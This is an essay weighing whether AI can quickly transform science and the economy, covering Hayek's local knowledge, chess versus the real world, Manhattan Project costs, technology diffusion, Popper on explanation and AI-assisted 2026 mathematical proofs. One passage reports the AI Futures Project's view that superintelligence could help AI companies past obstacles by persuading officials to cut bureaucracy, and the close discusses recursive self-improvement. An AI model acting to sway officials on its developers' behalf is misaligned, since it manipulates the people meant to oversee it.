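The classic account of knowledge that never reaches a central record is the economist Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), which argued that no one could ever have all the information needed to plan a whole economy. Hayek was arguing against socialists who wanted a government to do this by calculating the best use of everyone's resources from those resources and people's preferences. He agreed that the calculation would have an answer.

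An economy relies heavily on what Hayek called "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper earns a living by filling steamers that would otherwise sail half empty, and a factory manager knows which machine is idle this week. Statistics can't convey this knowledge to a planner because they lump together things that differ in location and quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. Hayek wanted to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot", who learns what he needs to know about the rest of the world from prices. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and thousands of users use less of it, though hardly any of them know why the price rose.

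Knowledge can be missing from the data even when it isn't tacit. A shipper who knows that a ship leaves half empty on Tuesday could easily say so, but nobody has asked him, and the information will be useless by Wednesday.

In a 1968 lecture, published in English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), Hayek made the stronger claim that competition is a way of discovering facts that would otherwise remain unknown or unused. The Cosmos Institute goes further, saying that entrepreneurs create the knowledge by acting. Its example is the Walkman, which Akio Morita of Sony launched in 1979, although the company's surveys had found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. People came to want one partly because it existed, so neither Morita nor a machine could have found their preference in the data of 1978. Morita had noticed people carrying large stereos to the beach, made a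 guess and tested it by selling the product. A machine could make that kind of guess too, but it would also have to wait for the sales figures to find out whether it was right.

The Cosmos Institute also describes a bank manager deciding whether to extend a loan. She senses that something is wrong from the borrower's posture, the rhythm of his speech and the contrast with earlier meetings. A bank could train a model on such meetings, but someone would first have to choose what to record, and might keep the transcript and the accounts but not the handshake. The institute concludes from this that AI can never fully escape human judgement, even in principle.

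That conclusion is too strong. A camera records many details that nobody chose to capture, and a network can learn which pauses matter. Banks also know which borrowers repaid, so they could check whether the manager's instinct predicts repayment better than a model does. The institute gives no evidence that it does. Still, a model can't use a handshake that nobody recorded, and the people who build a system may not realise what their data leave out. A tool from the medical software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

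### Could copies of an AI gather local knowledge?

Believers in rapid progress reply that AI can collect the missing knowledge. According to the Cosmos Institute, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argue that cameras, sensors and language models could turn tacit knowledge into data, and so weaken the traditional case for leaving decisions to people on the spot. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) points out that ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day, and asks how efficiently a model would need to learn to get something useful out of them. Copies of a model can also share what they learn, whereas much of an engineer's experience is lost when she retires.

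Pooling experience across sites could make learning much faster. Suppose that a fault stops a factory's main machine once a year, and that an engineer or an AI system has to see 30 cases to learn the warning signs. An engineer in one factory would need 30 years, while copies of an AI system pooling their experience from 1,000 similar factories would need about 11 days. Airlines get some of the same benefit by sharing accident reports, but few industries are as open about their failures.

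This works because the factories are alike. Data from 1,000 farms would show that low corners tend to flood, which narrows the search, but someone or something still has to look at this particular field after heavy rain. The fact about the half-empty ship goes out of date before it is worth sharing. Such local knowledge requires a copy on the spot, which Hayek's argument allows, because he showed that decisions should be made where the knowledge is but didn't show that a human has to make them. His essay is therefore a strong argument against a single superintelligence that plans the world from a data centre, but a much weaker one against millions of copies with separate jobs. Dwarkesh Patel had the second arrangement in mind when he answered Tyler Cowen.

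There are also practical obstacles. People type into a chatbot only what they can put into words, and they rarely come back to report how its advice turned out. Current models keep little of what they learn on the job unless an external system saves it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will have to learn complex work sector by sector, and sometimes one organisation at a time. Much of what organisations know is unwritten. Permission may be the biggest obstacle, because many organisations won't want to share sensitive data with an AI company or won't be legally allowed to.

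In the dispute over Anthropic's enzyme discovery, the company defended itself by saying it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations. A promise like that reassures scientists with unpublished results, but it also means copies of the model can't pool what those scientists tell them.

These obstacles need not be permanent. Millions of people gave up their location data in exchange for better maps, and companies might make a similar trade for better AI. But an AI system has to be used in many places before it can learn what people there know. Local knowledge could therefore make AI much more useful over several years of wide use, but it can't explain a sudden leap by a system that is still in the laboratory.

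### Why the world is unlike chess

Even a machine that knew everything people know would have to find out what happens when it tries something new. The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks chess has misled people about this. In *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, published in Understanding AI in 2023, he recalls a chess program that he and two fellow students wrote in 2001. It listed every possible sequence of four moves, scored the final positions by counting pieces, and worked backwards to the best move. It beat their professor. When Lee wrote the article, the strongest chess program, Stockfish, was rated 3545, and the top human player, Magnus Carlsen, was rated 2839. By the standard formula, that 706-point gap means Stockfish would score about 98% in a match between them.

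In chess, both players can see the whole board and each move has an exactly defined effect, so more computing power always helps by letting a program look further ahead. But a general doesn't know where all the enemy's troops are, and a company can't calculate whether customers will like a product. Thomas Edison tried 1,600 materials for his light bulb filament. Lee compares a language model with a physics student who has learned everything known in her field from 20 textbooks. Another 180 wouldn't make her superhuman, because they would mostly repeat what she already knew. For the same reason, he expected AI to level off near human performance on many tasks.

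Mathematics has not developed as Lee forecast, since AI has now solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. His distinction has held up better, because mathematics is like chess in the way he considers important. Its rules are exact, and a computer can check a proof without learning anything about the outside world.

A reader of the essay objected that the world has exact rules too, the laws of physics. The reader added that chess has far too many positions to search completely, so AlphaZero had to learn judgement by trial and error, much as people do. This is true, but AlphaZero practised on a perfect copy of the game at enormous speed, and nobody has a perfect, fast copy of a battlefield or a market.

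Narayanan and Kapoor compare the few hours AlphaZero needed to learn chess with the more than two decades it took to develop driverless cars. Developers had to make the cars reasonably safe at each stage before they could drive more miles and collect more data. The AI Futures Project replies that some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice. On this view, development was slow because the cars learned little from each mile, and there is no reason why future AI couldn't learn more from a mile than a teenager does.

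That is a good reply about learning, and it has become more plausible since 2025, because GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than most people to master a new game in ARC-AGI-3. It is less convincing about proving that a system is safe. American drivers kill roughly one person per 100 million miles. A new kind of car that was exactly that dangerous would have a 5% chance of covering 300 million miles without a death, so its makers would need about that many miles without a death to be 95% confident that it was safer, however quickly it had learned to drive. Examiners can license a teenager after a short test because they know how millions of earlier teenagers went on to drive. Simulators and data on minor crashes can reduce the number of miles needed, but somebody has to check first that they predict deaths.

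Nick Bostrom answered Lee differently, suggesting that a superintelligence could avoid most trial and error by choosing designs that work even if some of its assumptions are slightly off, as Lego bricks click together without careful measurement. Engineers already do this when they make a bridge stronger than their calculations require. The method works well against uncertainties the designer has thought of, but a safety margin in the steel doesn't help if the wind causes a problem the designer didn't foresee.

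### Los Alamos and the other 96%

The atomic bomb looks like the best historical evidence that thinking is a source of power. Many of the world's best physicists gathered at Los Alamos, New Mexico, and in just over two years they had a weapon that ended a war. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) breaks down the project's spending through 1945.

| Part of the project | Cost in 1945 dollars | Share |
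|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, mainly for enriching uranium | $1,188 million | 63% |
| Hanford, for making plutonium | $390 million | 21% |
| Raw materials | $103 million | 5% |
| Los Alamos, for designing the bombs | $74 million | 4% |
| Other research and development | $70 million | 4% |
| Government overhead | $37 million | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | $27 million | 1% |

If a superintelligence had done all the work of Los Alamos and all the other research for free, the Manhattan Project would still have cost about 92% as much. Half of the Los Alamos money went on buildings and equipment, so running the design laboratory took only about 2% of the project's total cost. The physicist Niels Bohr had said that nobody could build a bomb without turning the whole country into a factory, and after seeing the project he told a colleague that the Americans had done just that.

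Costs don't measure how much each part mattered. There would have been no bomb without the 4%, as J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945. He added that scientists alone wouldn't have produced one either. Wellerstein judges that German physicists weren't very far behind in their understanding, despite some mistakes, but that Germany never came close to an industrial programme.

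The project also tests Bostrom's idea about robust designs. Los Alamos at first planned to set off plutonium by firing one piece into another with a gun. In 1944 its physicists measured the first plutonium from the Oak Ridge reactor and found that it gave off far more stray neutrons than the tiny samples made earlier in a cyclotron. With that many neutrons, a plutonium gun would have blown itself apart before most of the explosion could happen. The laboratory had to reorganise around implosion, a much harder design in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium. The chemist Glenn Seaborg had already suspected that reactor plutonium would have this problem, so a cleverer team might have backed implosion from the start. That would have saved months of design work, but Hanford would not have delivered the plutonium any sooner.

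Better judgement could have saved more money at Oak Ridge. The project paid for three methods of enriching uranium because nobody knew which would work. If the planners had known that the largest plant, K-25, would be enough on its own, they could have saved up to $493 million, or 26% of the project's total cost. With K-25 alone, they probably couldn't have had the bomb as early, because in 1945 the plants worked in sequence and K-25 couldn't yet finish the job by itself.

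The official account of the bomb that the government published afterwards also had missing data. It concentrated on physics, because physicists around the world already knew most of it. Officials left out the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering know-how, which were the hard parts. A machine that learned about the bomb from that account would have learned much the same incomplete story as a reader who thinks Los Alamos did all the work.

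But the project is also evidence against the view that building always takes decades. The United States created a new industry in about three years, with some 130,000 workers. A government that is frightened enough and doesn't care about the cost can build very quickly, though not in days.

### From a discovery to its use

Francis Fukuyama, the Stanford political scientist, argues in *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* (2025) that a shortage of intelligence isn't what holds back economic growth. He recalls an engineer from a leading AI company who said that AGI would soon solve the problem of poor cities without clean water. Engineers already know how to build a good water system. The obstacles are residents who don't want to pay more, unions that fear for their members' jobs, a finance minister with other priorities and, in some places, armed gangs that resell water at extortionate prices.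 Fukuyama expects large gains from AI, but doubts forecasts of 10 to 20% growth a year, compared with the 2 to 3% that now counts as good.

The water example is convincing, but an invention can sometimes make a political problem irrelevant. Many poor countries never built good landline networks, for reasons much like those Fukuyama gives, and then mobile phones made landlines unnecessary. A water filter cheap enough for every household might make the gangs irrelevant too. Fukuyama is also too sweeping when he writes that no amount of superintelligence could simulate how material objects behave. Aircraft designers rely on such simulations every day, though they still have to test the plane in flight.

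Narayanan and Kapoor put these delays into a general theory. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products that use them, adopting those products, and diffusion, in which organisations change to make use of them. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts their theory with the scenario *AI 2027*, in which superintelligence emerges in relative isolation inside a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor think progress depends on repeated feedback between research and ordinary use, so they expect the economic effects of AI to take decades. Their main precedent is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors had little effect on productivity. The large gains came only after companies rearranged factories around production lines and changed how they trained and managed workers.

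A delay like this matters less than it may seem, because it postpones the gain from faster discovery without reducing it. Suppose a field produces ten useful discoveries a year, and each takes ten years to come into use. If machines raise the number to 100 a year, ten a year still come into use for the next decade, and 100 a year after that. But if the laboratories, factories, regulators and trial patients can handle only 20 discoveries a year, the other 80 join a queue each year, and more intelligence makes the queue longer. The forecast of a century of progress in a decade is wrong in both cases, but in the first it is only ten years too early.

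The AI Futures Project thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the wrong adopters. Hospitals may take decades to approve a prediction tool, but doctors already use AI without waiting for them. The group cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. It argues that the boldest users determine the pace of adoption, and that the most important of them will be AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face few regulations and already use their own models heavily. The group expects superintelligence, once these companies have it, to help them overcome the remaining obstacles, for example by persuading officials to reduce bureaucracy.

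Bold adopters do set the pace where they can act alone, as when a doctor consults a chatbot. Reorganising a hospital is a much larger change, and bold adopters have less influence where a project needs the cooperation of reluctant people, as in Fukuyama's city. The AI Futures Project accepts that industry is harder, especially where companies have to build robots and refit factories. It claims that superintelligence would overcome the other bottlenecks, but this assumes that superintelligence can be developed without first getting past them, which depends on how far AI can improve itself inside a laboratory. A 2026 reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, takes a middle position, agreeing that diffusion is slow in fields where safety matters but criticising Narayanan and Kapoor for using this to play down how large the effects will be.

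Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) have since partly answered this complaint in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but still think that human and organisational change will set the pace. They criticise both people who point to a bottleneck and stop there and people who expect superintelligence to remove every bottleneck. In their example, sceptics are right that clinical trials delay new medicines more than drug discovery does, but they also ask what prevents researchers from doing more of the testing on computers, and how regulators could work differently.

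The first Covid-19 vaccines show how much difference such changes can make. A new vaccine had usually taken around ten years, but American regulators authorised Moderna's in December 2020, eleven months after the company saw the virus's genetic sequence. Scientists had already spent decades on the underlying technology, and the pandemic supplied the infections that a trial needs. Most of the remaining time saved came from governments and companies overlapping the stages of testing and paying for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. Even so, nearly all of the eleven months came after Moderna had settled on the design, which took about two days.

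## Can machines trained on existing knowledge create new explanations?

Moderna could design its vaccine in two days because people had already thought of making vaccines from messenger RNA. Some critics expect AI to produce few ideas like that. They hold that an explanation doesn't exist until somebody invents it, so no machine can find a new one just by reading what people have written. This objection applies even to pure mathematics, where AI had its greatest successes in 2026 and where doubts about experiments and local knowledge hardly apply.

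### Conjectures and criticism

Karl Popper rejected the common view that scientists gather observations and then generalise from them. He once began a lecture by telling physics students in Vienna to take pencil and paper, observe carefully and write down what they saw. They asked what he wanted them to observe. Popper thought that people observe with some problem in mind, and that this problem comes from what they already believe.

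In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963) and later books, he described the growth of knowledge as a cycle:

P₁ → TT → EE → P₂

Someone starts with a problem (P₁), proposes a tentative theory (TT) and tries to eliminate its errors (EE), which leads to a new problem (P₂). In the 1840s, for example, astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from its predicted path. Urbain Le Verrier guessed that an unknown planet was pulling on it and calculated where the planet should be. In 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune about a degree from that spot. Le Verrier later proposed another unknown planet, Vulcan, to explain the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Vulcan does not exist, and the right explanation turned out to be general relativity. Both guesses were reasonable, and astronomers had to look at the sky to find out which was true.

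On this theory, a machine that only extends patterns in its data will never produce a new explanation, but the theory doesn't rule out creative machines. Popper compared conjecture and criticism to mutation and natural selection, which produced the eye without any understanding. A machine that made varied guesses and discarded the bad ones would be doing what Popper said scientists do.

Drawing on Popper's account, David Deutsch argued in *Creative Blocks* (2012) that the ability to create new explanations separates a general intelligence from every other program. People who had only ever seen years begin with "19" still expected 2000 to follow 1999, because they understood how calendars work. Deutsch believes AGI is possible, since physics allows a computer to do anything a brain can. But he predicted that nobody would build it without first understanding how minds create explanations, and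 that improving existing kinds of AI would not produce it.

In a public conversation in Berlin in September 2025, Sam Altman asked Deutsch whether he would change his mind if a future model worked out quantum gravity and could explain why it had chosen that problem and how it had solved it. Deutsch said he would. This test is demanding because the machine has to choose the problem as well as solve it.

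### Guessing the cause

The computer scientist Erik Larson makes a related argument in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), using a distinction from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Someone who knows that a house's fuse has blown can *deduce* that the lights will be off. Someone who has seen the lights fail every time the heater and the kettle were on together can conclude by *induction* that it will happen again. Someone who knows only that the lights are off may guess that the fuse has blown, because that would explain it. Peirce called this last kind of inference *abduction*. Such a guess can easily be wrong, since the whole street may have lost power.

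Larson argues that early AI automated deduction and machine learning automates induction, but that nobody knows how to automate abduction, which is inferring an explanation for a surprising fact. Such a fact has endless possible explanations, yet people can think of a few plausible ones. He predicts that systems trained on data won't do this, however large they become. In *5 More Mistakes About AI*, he adds that benchmarks are "closed-world" tests, where the problems are chosen in advance and the answers are already known, so a high score doesn't establish general intelligence. He attributes the rising scores on the ARC puzzles to developers optimising for the test.

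But neural networks have already learned many skills that nobody knew how to program. GPT-6 Astra also inferred the hidden rules of the games in ARC-AGI-3, which is abduction on a small scale. Larson's point about closed worlds still applies, because somebody designed each game so that a player could work out its rules.

### Do language models have ideas of their own?

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a debate with fellow researcher Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen calls an idea "originary" if the thinker came up with it instead of copying it. A student who reinvents an old theorem has had an originary idea, even though others had it first. Benson-Tilsen thinks children learn mostly this way, for example by forming the concept of a chair largely on their own and then attaching the word "chair" to it. He thinks language models don't do this, and that this is why they perform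 poorly on truly novel tasks. He asks why anyone should assume that success on familiar tasks will carry over to novel ones.

Demski, who expects AGI much sooner, agreed that the models performed poorly. He could learn category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, by using a model as an interactive textbook. But when he asked it to apply the theory in a slightly unusual way, it made basic mistakes. When he asked it to prove a new theorem, the proof usually included a step that assumed the conclusion. Newer versions made the same error, but it was harder to spot.

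He expected this to improve because the training methods had changed. A model that learns only by imitating human writing can't be expected to do much better than the writers. If people rate its answers, it can improve until they can no longer tell a better answer from a worse one. Developers now also train models on tasks that a program can grade, such as a calculation with a known result, where neither limit applies.

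Demski also describes what a model might derive from existing knowledge. The "deductive closure" of human knowledge contains every conclusion that follows from what people already know. The "inductive closure" adds patterns that nobody has stated. In one experiment, models trained only on the inputs and outputs of a hidden function could sometimes write out the function. For example, if 2 produces 7 and 5 produces 16, one might guess 3x + 1. Much of what people call originality could lie inside these closures, because two facts may be published in different journals decades before anybody combines them.

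In mathematics, the deductive closure of a set of axioms contains every theorem that can be proved from them, so a computer could in principle find each one by listing all possible proofs. But if every step offered just ten choices, there would be 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible proofs of a thousand steps, far too many to search, so a mathematician needs ideas about where to look. If Benson-Tilsen were right that models can't originate ideas, and this continued to hold, models should have failed at problems where all the known ideas had failed.

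### Four problems that AI helped solve

Most of the checking in 2026 used Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A person or machine writes out every step of a proof, and a small program called a kernel checks each one against fixed logical rules. Checking a proof is much easier than finding it, just as confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 is easier than finding the factors of 8,051.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Since the 1930s, mathematicians had asked whether a smooth flow in three dimensions must stay smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the speed can become infinite. In the proof, a fluid starts at rest, a smooth outside force acts on it, and a vortex spirals inward, stretching and speeding up until the equations break down. The total energy stays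 finite. The hard part was making enormous terms in the equations cancel so exactly that the force stays smooth while the speed grows without bound.

About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify it in Lean. OpenAI's staff didn't supply the vortex, but they guided the search. They asked some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to find a counterexample. They also set easier problems. When about 100 agents solved one, on fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents from other projects to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They then used OpenAI's coding tool to collect each group's best ideas and pass them to the others.

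Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, dispute how much credit OpenAI deserves. They had been working privately on the same family of problems, using several companies' models to extend Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa's research on fluids under an outside force. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) describes the strategy as repeatedly adding small, rapid ripples to a flow, so that the slower motion amplifies each new ripple until that ripple dominates. By August the pair had a result for fluids without viscosity. The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) reports that OpenAI began its own effort on 1 September, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the great problems.

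Buckmaster found it suspicious that OpenAI had succeeded by including an outside force, since he knew of hardly anyone else taking that route. He says he doesn't know whether the company used the pair's work. OpenAI says that its staff and agents saw none of it before publication, that the proofs differ significantly, and that it had tried every version of the problem, which would explain how its agents came to the one with a force. It initially said it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) reports the company as saying that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. Whoever is right, OpenAI learned from the rumour that the problem might be close to being solved, which is valuable to know when deciding where to send 10,000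 agents.

In November Buckmaster and Alpöge proved that a fluid can break down with no outside force, again with a lot of help from AI. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, says they followed one of the routes experts had expected. They built an approximate solution numerically, then proved that an exact one lies close to it. Lean has checked this proof too.

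**The 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths hypotheses** concerned the speed of algorithms. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero, as −7, 2 and 5 do. A simple method takes about n² steps. Finding the shortest routes between every pair of points in a network of n points takes about n³ steps. In decades, researchers had found only savings too small to lower either exponent, and most assumed that nobody would ever lower them. They used the two hypotheses to argue that many other problems can't be solved much faster than with known methods.

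In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses by reducing the running-time exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and the two computer scientists worked through it, simplified it and strengthened the result. The practical gain is tiny, since the new 3SUM exponent alone would save about 1% of the steps for a list of a million numbers. But the literature the model learned from mostly treated these hypotheses as true, so the model can't have found the proof by repeating what experts believed.

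**The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture** is about when quantum computers have a large advantage. Suppose a quantum computer answers a yes-or-no question about a long string of random bits after consulting the string T times. The probability that it answers yes is a polynomial in those bits, of degree at most 2T. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that if such a polynomial varies noticeably, at least one bit must have a noticeable influence on it. If they are right, an ordinary computer can read the most influential bit, simplify the polynomial and repeat until it can predict the answer for most strings. It has to consult the string more times than the quantum computer, but not exponentially more.

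The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that a startup, Physical Superintelligence, proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in November. Its research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day. People had posed the conjecture and built the system that searched for a proof. Lean certified the result, and Aaronson writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts have gone through and understood the proof.

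The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about how regularly prime numbers occur. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard formula estimates 78,628. If the hypothesis is true, the formula's error at a million can't exceed about 550, and for larger numbers that limit grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number. Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, which encodes the primes. He conjectured that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, all the points where the function equals zero lie on a single line.

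Alpöge proved it with Claude in about six weeks. He writes in the note announcing the proof that he had combined two ideas in a simplified setting and guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. The argument derives from Sergei Stepanov's proof of a similar statement in an easier setting. Stepanov's proof uses polynomials that equal zero several times over at the same point, as (x − 2)³ does at x = 2. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this repetition. Claude proposed imitating the repetition with a long chain of "theta lifts", which carry functions from one kind of symmetry to another, and worked out how long the chain should be. Alpöge writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" and that he has little mastery of some of the mathematics it used.

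The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, with no conventional paper. A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, declared "full confidence" in the proof. Several independently written kernels had accepted it, and two tools had confirmed that it proves the hypothesis exactly as Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already stated it. The second check matters because a kernel can't detect that someone has proved the wrong statement. There has been less argument over credit than with Navier–Stokes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, has a 940-page manuscript on a different possible proof, which Masullo says is far from ready.

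### Which doubts survive

These results refute the claim that language models can only repeat or lightly rearrange what people have written. Mathematicians knew about theta lifts long before 2026, but nobody had used a long chain of them to prove the Riemann hypothesis. It is hard to see where the parts of a correct proof that Alpöge says he hasn't mastered could have come from, if not from Claude, even though one might discount his praise because he works for the company that makes it. Demski and Benson-Tilsen agreed that models had textbook knowledge but failed on new questions, and that they wrote proofs that assumed their conclusions. This no longer describes the best models.

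Larson's prediction also looks much weaker. Looking for a proof often means guessing a statement from which the desired theorem would follow, and then checking whether it is true. The guess has the same form as Peirce's abduction, though it concerns a theorem rather than a surprising event. In Popper's terms, the agents made conjectures and eliminated errors on an enormous scale. The events of 2026 therefore fit Popper's theory of how knowledge grows fairly well, but they count against the belief that only people can carry out the process.

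Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result amazing but thinks current AI could not have produced it alone, because an exceptional mathematician guided the work throughout. That may well be true of this proof, but it is less true of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, and OpenAI's guidance on Navier–Stokes was mostly about where to send agents and which of their ideas to share. Marcus also wrote that, as far as he had heard, the Riemann proof introduced no new techniques, which is hard to reconcile with Alpöge's account of the chain.

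A more serious objection is that a correct proof may explain nothing. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, distinguish a *logical* proof, which a machine can check, from an *intelligible* one, which people can understand and use. Until recently, proofs were usually both, because nobody could write a very complicated proof without understanding why the theorem was true. They argue that OpenAI had given an answer to the Navier–Stokes problem but not yet a solution. The Riemann proof was an even clearer case. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reported three days after the announcement that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from beginning to end. Alpöge had a prose version of more than 250,000 pages but decided not to release it.

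The gap is closing quickly, partly with AI's help. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records that five days after the announcement, a group at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. Rubinstein has also drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three companies' models, but it reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements that it doesn't prove, so the proof is not yet fully understood. Experts do already understand the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams understood theirs well enough to improve it. In those cases, a machine trained on existing knowledge produced a new explanation of why a mathematical statement is true.

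The claim that people still supply the important questions and concepts has held up better. People had posed all four problems, one of them 167 years earlier, and had built most of the tools. According to Tao, the Riemann proof appears to use the full power of the Langlands program, a network of conjectures and theorems connecting number theory with the study of symmetry. Nobody has yet reported an AI that invented a concept of that importance or posed a question that changed the direction of a field.

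There are small signs of progress. In August 2026, an employee's request about the Riemann hypothesis led Claude to a different result about the zeta function, which Anthropic describes as an unintended by-product. Claude offered to write it up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. So a model can notice an interesting result that nobody requested. The lack of larger examples may also reflect what companies have tried. Solving a famous problem makes headlines, but a new concept may take decades to show its worth, and few people have set 10,000 agents to look for one.

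If people do have to keep supplying the questions, that affects whether AI is an independent scientist more than how fast it makes discoveries. People already have plenty of unanswered questions, including how to cure most cancers. But work on hard problems also produces new concepts. Ernst Kummer's work on Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1840s, for example, helped create modern algebra even though it didn't prove the theorem. Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned that an AI-generated solution to Navier–Stokes might spoil the problem as a source of further advances. He thought the problem was valuable mainly for those advances, since engineers and weather forecasters already know from experience how well the equations work. If a machine answered every famous question at once, mathematicians could have fewer reasons to invent new concepts.

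### Why mathematics is the best case for Plato

A Lean kernel, like the boy in the *Meno*, can check each step of a mathematical argument without measuring anything. Because mathematics doesn't have to wait for experiments, a machine that reasons a thousand times faster can make mathematical discoveries a thousand times faster. It may also start with nearly everything it needs, because mathematicians publish their definitions and proofs, while a chemist's paper can leave out much of the skill that made the experiment work.

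Popper held that people create knowledge, but even he thought some mathematical facts are discovered. In his view, people invented the sequence of whole numbers and then discovered the primes, which nobody had intended to put there. Once the numbers exist, the facts about them don't depend on anyone's opinion, and a machine can look for those facts without inventing the numbers again.

The 2026 proofs therefore support the strong form of premise 2 within mathematics, where reasoning from the existing record reached important truths that nobody knew. The agents still needed a lot of trial and error. The group that solved Navier–Stokes exchanged 2.7 million messages, and most attempts in such a search fail. But a failed proof wastes only computing time, and the agents can start another immediately.

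The implications for other fields depend on whether the ability transfers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Marcus replies that mathematics is unusually easy to test. Alpöge and Claude relied on Lean and on more than two million lines of mathematics that people had already added to its library, and biology and business have nothing equivalent. Both could be right, because much of software and engineering can be tested, but tests in biology and business are often slow or impossible.

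### Problems without a quick check

Checking a mathematical result can also require judgment. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that on 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI released competing Lean proofs that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, are different. Anthropic's paper noted that only AI readers had judged whether its formal statements matched the informal claims. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had written and examined the formal statement beforehand. If nobody has done that, someone has to judge whether the machine has answered the intended question, because the kernel that checks the proof can't.

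The judgement is even harder in physics. VentureBeat describes work by Nathaniel Craig, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, on defining the Standard Model (the theory of the known particles and every force except gravity) on a grid of points instead of continuous space. Craig supplied a strategy, and GPT-6 Astra did most of the detailed proof, parts of it in Lean. Craig calls the outcome "far more an answer in principle than an answer in practice", because nobody has yet shown that the grid version has all the properties physicists need, or that it behaves properly as the grid becomes finer. GPT-6 Astra proved precise statements, but physicists have to decide how much of the original problem those statements solve.

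The gap is larger for tasks with no formal statement. Models designed evaluations for METR, whose staff judged none of them useful, in the same year that AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that someone can verify and its performance on open-ended ones. METR also reports that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, so the chasm may be growing because they are improving even faster on verifiable tasks. Progress on open-ended tasks is hard to measure because, by definition, they lack a reliable score.

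The closest anyone has come to Deutsch's test is an 83-page paper on quantum gravity from 25 November. Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford who also works for OpenAI, wrote it with extensive help from GPT-6 Astra. It proposes a quantum theory of gravity in empty space, built from intersecting cones of light, and claims to recover Einstein's equations at low energies and the standard formula for the entropy of a black hole. Other physicists are contesting it, and no proof-checking kernel has verified it. Because Chandrasekaran took part throughout, even a correct theory would not show that a machine had chosen the problem and could explain why. Even if the mathematics holds up, no experiment can yet test the theory, which is also true of other theories of quantum gravity.

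## Would AI that does AI research escape these limits?

People who expect AGI soon can accept much of what sceptics say about cells, factories and markets, because at first they need AI to be good only at AI research, where experiments can be quick. A researcher with an idea for a better training method can write some code, train a small model overnight and compare the scores in the morning, whereas physicists may wait decades for an experiment that can test a theory of quantum gravity.

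AI research suits AI unusually well. Most of it is programming and mathematics, which models do best. The experiments run on computers the company already owns, so researchers don't have to recruit patients, build a collider or get a government's approval. Many results are numbers that a program can compare. If AI took over this work, recursive self-improvement could produce a system with much better judgement about which biology experiments to run, though it would still have to run them. The argument is about how soon a very capable machine could exist, and only indirectly about how fast it would cure diseases.

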